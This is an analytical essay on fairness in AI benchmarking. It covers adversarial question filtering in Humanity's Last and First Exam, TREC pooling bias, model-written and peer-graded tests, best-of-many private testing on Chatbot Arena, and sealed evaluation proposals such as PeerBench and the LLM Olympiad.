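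The reviewers missed some errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions examined closely had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If the whole exam were like that sample, a model that always gave the correct answer would score about 84%, so a score of 74.2% would be about 10 points below the maximum. A 2025 analysis that Phan and colleagues cite estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

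The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers have used a much gentler filter for the opposite purpose, to find questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried each new question four times on five models and kept it if any model made even one mistake. They then wrote variants of each question they kept, and screened them in the same way on those five models and two newer ones. The final exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four similar questions.

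The models on the panel still do fairly well because a question needed only one mistake by one model to be kept. On a single try, GPT-5.5 gets 84.5% of the final questions right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%. These scores are far higher than the near-zero scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

A different weakness of the rule is that the least reliable models on the panel probably let in the most questions. Their particular blind spots therefore get more weight, and so may those of their successors. The panel that screened the variants had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came first and second on the exam. But Google's models came third and fifth while Anthropic's best came ninth, with the same number of models on the panel, so the panel's make-up can't be the main explanation for the order.

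Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the filtering and note that 16 of the 18 models in their main ranking came out after they finished collecting questions. This rules out most of the direct penalty. However, they also used answers from some of the ranked models in the final quality checks and to decide which variants to drop. They add that models do about equally well on the original questions and the variants, but this is weak evidence about the effect of filtering, since both went through a filter.

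Their main finding is that even the best models are not fully consistent. The top five answer about 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly's team also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the five average 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, gets 92.4%. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model fails at simple tasks in everyday use, because the team selected questions that caused failures.

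Selection inflated the human score in the same way that it deflated the models' scores. Four people answered each original question, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. On the remaining questions, the same people's answers were 90.8% correct, up from 80.3% on the full set. Some of that rise is luck, so four new people would probably do a little worse.

### All the tested models, or none

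If filtering against one model is unfair, organisers could filter against every model in the test or against none. The table below shows the results for the 100 candidates if A, B and a newcomer C each solve half of them independently. It ignores the rebound on a second run.

| Items the organisers keep | Number kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Those A fails | 50 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
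| Those both A and B fail | 25 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Those A or B or both fail | 75 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Half screened by A alone, half by B alone | 50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Filtering against both models restores fairness between A and B in every case, but C gains an advantage because it arrived too late to be used in the filtering. Keeping only the items that every model fails is the worst choice, because it leaves only luck and inconsistency to separate A from B. It also wastes most of the candidate items. If five models each independently solve 60% of the candidates, about one in 100 would survive, so a 500-item test would require nearly 49,000 candidates.

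The last row of the table is more promising. Suppose the organisers of the 500-item test try each candidate item on just one of the five developers' models, chosen at random, keep the items that the model fails, and stop when each model has failed 100. This takes about 1,250 candidates. Each of the five models then scores 0% on the 100 items it failed and 60% on the other 400, for a total of 48%, while a newcomer F scores 60%.

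This is the own-item advantage in reverse, and the same remedy works. The organisers can compare A and B on the 300 items that neither screened, and A and F on the 400 that A didn't screen. Every pair then ties, as it should. A later model from A's developer should count as A, since it may have inherited A's mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam can't be repaired this way, because every question had to get past the whole group of screening models.

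Filtering with a system that isn't being tested is simpler. The organisers can use an old or weak one, as the SAT Competition does with MiniSat, and remove only the items it solves easily. The test will be easier, and a model descended from the filtering system may still be at a slight disadvantage. This seems the better default for most pooled tests. Screening on the tested models makes sense only if the weaker filter leaves so many easy items that the organisers can't tell the leading models apart.

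### Search engines and the TREC pool

Tests of search engines have the opposite bias, because a system's successes decide what goes into the test. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, gives competing search systems the same queries and document collection. The collection is too large for anyone to read in full, so the organisers pool the top results from the participating systems, often the first 100 from each, and have people judge only those for relevance. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant.

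A system that stayed out of the pool can lose points for this. Suppose 100 documents are relevant to a query, and A, B and C each find 50 of them independently. If only A and B contribute to the pool, the judges learn of 75 relevant documents. A and B each get credit for 50 of the 75, or 67%. C also found 50, but the judges know of only about 37 or 38 of those, so C gets credit for half of the 75, or 50%. C ends up 17 points behind A and B, the same margin by which the newcomer led with adversarial filtering.

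TREC researchers can estimate this bias with a leave-one-out check:

1. They take one system, say A, and find the relevant documents that only A contributed to the pool.
2. They treat those documents as unjudged, as if A had never taken part.
3. They score A again and see how much it loses.

In the example, A contributed 25 relevant documents that B missed. Without them the pool has 50, of which A found 25, so A's score drops from 67% to 50%, the same as C's. It's better to leave out all of a team's systems at once. Two versions of one system will mostly find the same documents, so leaving out only one would remove few documents from the pool.

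When many varied systems contribute to the pool, each adds little that the others missed. Justin Zobel's *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998) found that leaving a system out usually changed its score very little. But *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (Buckley and others, 2007) described a larger collection on which one unusual system's score fell sharply when it was left out. Most documents in the pool contained the obvious words from the query, and that system had found relevant ones that didn't. So a small average drop in score doesn't guarantee that the pool will be fair to a system built on a new idea.

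AI benchmarks could use the same check if the organisers keep records of the screening. For Humanity's Last Exam, they would add back the questions they rejected only because one particular model solved them, then score that model again. For Humanity's First Exam, they would remove the questions that only one model failed. If the model's position hardly changed, readers could worry less about the filter.

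### Models that write the items

Some researchers also let language models write the questions. A model that writes questions it can answer biases the test in its own favour, which is the opposite of what happens when it is used as a filter. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions on subjects it knew well and mark other models' answers. Experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of these questions and found them all correct. GPT-4 would therefore have done very well on its own exam, but the exam was so easy that this gave it little advantage. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of the questions.

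A harder test written this way would be more worrying. If A's model writes the items and the answer key, it can score 100% even where the key is wrong. If the organisers then keep only the items that B's model fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, as in the test that Wohnig and colleagues described.

Bai and colleagues tried to reduce such biases by having four models examine each other. Each wrote 100 questions and marked the other three models' answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks.

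| Model answering | Marked by Claude | Marked by ChatGPT | Marked by Bard | Marked by Vicuna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | – | 98 | 100 | 96 | 98.0 |
| ChatGPT | 41 | – | 100 | 95 | 78.6 |
| Bard | 41 | 99 | – | 92 | 77.3 |
| Vicuna | 42 | 98 | 99 | – | 79.6 |

Claude seems to be far ahead, but only because it marked harshly and did not mark its own answers. The same distortion arises when a developer's own items are left out of its score and that developer has written the hardest ones. Bai's team also calculated an average in which the best score from each examiner counts as 100. On that average, Claude gets 99.7 and Vicuna 99.3, a difference of about one answer in 300.

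*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, January 2026), a larger experiment, directly measured whether models do better on their own questions. Twelve models wrote 35 questions each. Every model answered all 420 questions and scored the answers from 1 to 10, without being told which model had written each one. The ranking excluded the scores that models gave themselves.

On average, models scored just 0.039 points higher on their own questions than on the others, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

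These individual figures partly reflect how hard each model's questions were. If Gemini wrote easy questions, it would do well on them, but so would the other models. This doesn't affect the average, because every model wrote the same number of questions and answered all of them. One model's easy questions raise its own figure and lower the other models' figures by the same total amount.

Margalit and colleagues also warn against reading much into the individual figures, because the 11 scores for one answer aren't independent. If they were, Gemini's advantage would be more than four standard errors from zero. If all 11 judges always agreed, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and one would expect a gap like Gemini's by chance among 12 models. Pairs of judges had an average correlation of about 0.6, so the actual standard error is somewhere between these two cases.

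The experiment gives no good evidence that models write questions that favour themselves, but its conditions made such bias somewhat less likely. The models were not told to write questions that suited them, and nobody had trained them on the questions beforehand. The questions also seem to have been easy. When one of the researchers checked 588 answers, 90.3% earned at least 7 out of 10.

The models also wrote many of the same questions. Eleven questions came word for word from two or more models, and only 346 of the 420 were distinct once paraphrases were merged. In reasoning and logic, 38% were redundant. This overlap would hide some of any advantage a model had on its own questions, and it means that 12 models offer less variety than 12 people might.

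The choice of judge also matters. Margalit's team tried the same peer scoring on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions with known answers. The scores models received from each other had a correlation of 0.90 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. On the questions the models had written, peer scores correlated only moderately (0.52) with the human check across individual answers.

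Humanity's First Exam shows that helping to make a test doesn't always put a model ahead. Google's Gemini generated most of the pictures and marked all the answers, yet OpenAI's models scored best on the questions with pictures. Gemini may still have had a small advantage, if OpenAI's models are better at these tasks. A fairer check would be to have several companies' models generate the pictures and see whether each does better on the ones it made.

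## Equal timing and equal attempts

Even if outsiders wrote the 500 items, no developer has seen them, and A to E all take the same test, the comparison can be unfair. A might take the test 27 times while the others take it once, learn more from its results than they do, or enter six months later. The best-studied example is Chatbot Arena, where one company tried 27 versions of a model before releasing one.

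### The best of 27 tries

Suppose A prepares 27 variants of its model, all with a true score of 60%, and publishes only the best result. On a 500-item test, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The highest of 27 independent scores averages about 2.0 standard errors above the true score, so A can expect to publish about 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points without a better model. A's chance of finishing first rises from 20% to about 87%, because it has 27 of the 31 equally good entries.

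This assumes that luck affects each variant independently, which overstates the gain. All the variants are tested on the same 500 items, so an easy set raises all their scores together. They are also versions of one model, so they tend to solve the same items. Suppose every variant solves the same 250 items, misses the same 150, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 100. The standard deviation between variants is then only 1 point, and picking the best of 27 gains about 2 points. In general, if the variants' scores have correlation *ρ*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*).

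If some variants really are better than others, A gains more by choosing among them, but part of that gain is genuine.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The organisers, who have operated as LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena, turn these votes into scores. A model with score R₁ should beat one with score R₂ with probability

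1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

LMSYS (2024) published rules that let a developer test an unreleased model under an anonymous label and get the result privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how developers used this option. Eight of its 13 authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

The researchers used about 2 million past battles (pairs of answers with a vote), leaderboard records for 243 models from 42 developers, and prompts that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models. To find private tests, which the organisers remove from the data they release, the team wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked each model to identify itself and its developer. The organisers discard votes from such conversations, so this shouldn't have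 affected the ranking.

The program found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from universities. It found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. Meta was about to release Llama 4, and the model it made public entered the main leaderboard in second place.

Models can be wrong about who made them, and some of the organisers' own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT. The study identified seven of Meta's 27 models from one to four answers each. But those seven had numbered names in a single series, and the organisers don't dispute the count in their reply to the study.

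The version of Llama 4 that did so well was also not the one people could download. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The organisers then added the downloadable version separately.

### How much the private tests were worth

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates from a simulation that testing 20 variants would raise a developer's best score by about 50 points, but a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of only about 11 points, even after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

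Most of this disagreement is about which gains to count. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the study's formula gives an upper bound of 17.7 points on the gain. The usual calculation for the best of 50 gives about 14, close to LMArena's figure. The study gets larger gains by assuming that the variants differ in quality. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers object that the researchers chose the size of those differences themselves, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

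Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value the study uses as an example. The best of 27 will then score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that model, and only 4 are luck. If the variants differ this much, LMArena is right that luck plays a small part. But the search still favours developers that can afford many variants, and it finds the model that appeals most to Chatbot Arena's voters, which may not be the most capable one. The customised Llama 4 shows how much a tested model can differ from the released one.

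The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But that noise makes a second try useful, because it gives a developer another chance at a lucky score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

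LMArena's other defence is that any lucky gain fades as new votes come in. But it fades slowly if the old votes stay in the average. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the gain would remain. Leaving out votes from before the release would remove it immediately. This seems feasible, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 the organisers recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes since the start of that month.

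### Unequal feedback

Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send to it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

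The study found that fully open-source models made up roughly 9% of the leaderboard, and that adding open-weight models raised the share to 38.6%. LMArena objected that the share of open models was 40.9%, not 8.8%, but its figure is close to the study's combined total.

Some models also appeared much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of the sampled battles, while no model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI exceeded 3.4%. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference, because each is the highest of many small daily samples, and a company with more models has more chances of a high figure. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That's a reasonable policy for a chat website, but it gives the leading developers more data for improving their models.

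To test how useful the data are, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Chatbot Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared the three models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
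|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way. The objection is fair, although the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings. A more basic problem is that the experiment can't distinguish overfitting from useful practice. Training on real conversations may simply have made the model better at conversation, which MMLU wouldn't measure.

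Some of the advantage could still come from seeing the test in advance, because people keep asking the same things. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. A developer with a large share of one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's test.

### What the organisers changed

In its first public response, LMArena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't just report their highest score from testing. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of models and release the winner. LMArena also pointed out that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use them. But it promised to state in future that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear.

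Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, sets out the later rules. The table compares them with the study's five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, only what the system can handle |
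| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age, price and quality |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still has no limit on variants and no duty to publish private scores.

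Other changes help more. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model gets enough new votes after its release. The original plan was to label only models from developers who had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers all developers but doesn't specify the number of votes. A developer that lets Arena list a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion. Arena now also limits how often very common prompts count and gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. This makes the scores fairer, but the frequently shown models still collect more data.

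The lack of a limit on attempts matters most, because it favours whoever can build the most variants. A limit of three would reduce the gain in the 500-item example from 4.4 points to 1.9. Publishing every score would be even better, because readers could see how many attempts a developer needed.

### Testing every model at once

Even with one attempt each, developers may take the test at different times. Wohnig and colleagues, who proposed PeerBench, point out two ways this can be unfair. A developer whose earlier model was tested may have kept the items. And contributors who write items after a model comes out can try them on it and submit the ones that help or hurt it.

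They therefore set two conditions for the fairest possible score:

1. Contributors write the items before the model's release, and nobody else sees them until the test.
2. All eligible models answer the same items at the same time, and the organisers never use those items for scoring again.

The first condition is less secure than it looks, because a new model often resembles its predecessor. A contributor who wants to help A can try items on A's current model and guess how the next model will do on them.

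PeerBench could run on either of two schedules. With *scoring on request*, a new model immediately answers whatever items are in use. This is convenient for developers and works even if new items arrive irregularly. But suppose A's January model answered all 500 items, and 250 of them are still in use when A enters a new model in June. If A has trained on those 250, the new model will score 80% instead of 60%. PeerBench would treat the June score as preliminary until all the old items had retired. The organisers could also score the new model only on the other 250 items, but this would raise the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.1.

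With *synchronised rounds*, developers register for a testing window, and all the models take the same sealed test when the window closes. The windows would last 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. This meets the second condition, but developers have to wait for their results, and each round uses up its items. Monthly rounds of 500 items would need 6,000 items a year. At two working days per item, that would take about 50 people working full time.

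Wohnig's team would like to set aside some items for each schedule and show on the leaderboard which schedule produced each score. The prototype prioritises scoring on request, which suits developers who want quick feedback. But a ranking that people use to compare companies should rely on the synchronised rounds, even if there are only two or three a year.

### The LLM Olympiad

Cruz and Aji propose a single exam of this kind, the LLM Olympiad, to complement ordinary benchmarks. It would keep authors and entrants apart, and would otherwise work as follows.

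1. The organisers publish a syllabus with the answer format, the scoring rules, and limits on time and length. An example allows 30 seconds per item and 1,000 characters per answer. The syllabus doesn't reveal what kinds of task will appear.
2. Authors propose tasks. A committee selects them, checks for overlap with existing material, seals the set and publishes its hash.
3. Developers submit their models and can't change them afterwards.
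4. The organisers run every model under the same harness. They decide beforehand how many runs count and allow a retry only after a technical fault. If they find a bug, they announce it, fix it and test everyone again.
5. They publish the scores, then the tasks, the scoring programs and the harness.

Nobody has tried this yet. For a pilot, Cruz and Aji suggest using five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 items each, testing for one or two weeks, and publishing the tasks within another two to four weeks.

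Freezing the models prevents A from picking the best of 27 results. A can still try 27 variants on other benchmarks and enter the winner, but any luck that variant had there won't carry over to the new items. The organisers would have to allow only one entry per company, because otherwise A could enter all 27.

Hiding the kinds of task makes it harder for developers to train on similar items, which they can still do when only the items are secret. But the result then depends heavily on which few tasks the committee chooses. Suppose a model's true score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With eight tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives its average score a standard error of 3.5 points, however many items each task contains. Cruz and Aji acknowledge this danger and recommend reporting the score on each task as the main result.

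The sealing is also less complete for models already on sale. The organisers would ask for tasks that are difficult for language models, so authors would naturally try their ideas on the models they have, which would put those models at the same disadvantage as the ones used in adversarial filtering.

### Models that stay on a company's servers

The organisers can freeze a model only if they have a copy of it. The leading commercial models usually stay on their developers' servers, so the organisers would have to send the items there and trust the developer not to change anything. Cruz and Aji accept such models but would rank their results separately, as having a lower level of assurance. Developers would have to name the exact version and promise not to update it during the test.

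The organisers could also send some items twice and look for inconsistent answers. This might reveal a developer that switched models halfway through, but not one that secretly used a stronger system from start to finish. If A's servers answered every item ten times and returned the most common answer, A would probably look more consistent than an honest developer. An honest developer could also fail the check if its model answers with some randomness.

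A long testing period gives developers another way to rig the results. Over two weeks, A's staff could read the first items, work out what kinds of task were on the test and adjust the model for the rest. The organisers can prevent most of this by sending all the items at once. At 30 seconds per item, 5,000 items would take about 42 hours one after another, but under an hour if the servers handled 50 at a time.

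The Olympiad would therefore give its strongest guarantees for models that anyone can download, but many readers will mainly want to compare closed models. Sealed computers like the one Google and MLCommons tried could strengthen the guarantees for closed models, if they can handle the largest ones.

### Comparing models from different rounds

If developer A scores 60% in one round and newcomer F scores 66% in the next, F may have the better model or the second test may have been easier. Giving F the first test wouldn't show which, because those items are now public and F may have trained on them. Organisers should instead give A's old model the second test, which is safe as long as they still have the frozen copy.

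This often won't be possible with closed models, because companies withdraw old versions. The organisers can instead use a third model that took both tests. If B's frozen model scores 60% in the first round and 66% in the second, the second test was probably about six points easier, and A and F are about equal. This comparison is less precise, with a standard error of 4.4 points for the difference between A and F, compared with 3.1 if they had taken the same test. Using five models that took both tests reduces the standard error to 3.4. The method also assumes that the second test was easier for all models by about the same amount.

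That assumption can fail if the mix of topics changes, as it has on Chatbot Arena. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of the final ranking, because its old results no longer reflected the current mix. The models' strengths were chosen for the simulation, so it shows only that the problem can occur. A series of sealed rounds can address this by fixing the share of each broad skill in advance and bringing several varied models forward from one round to the next.
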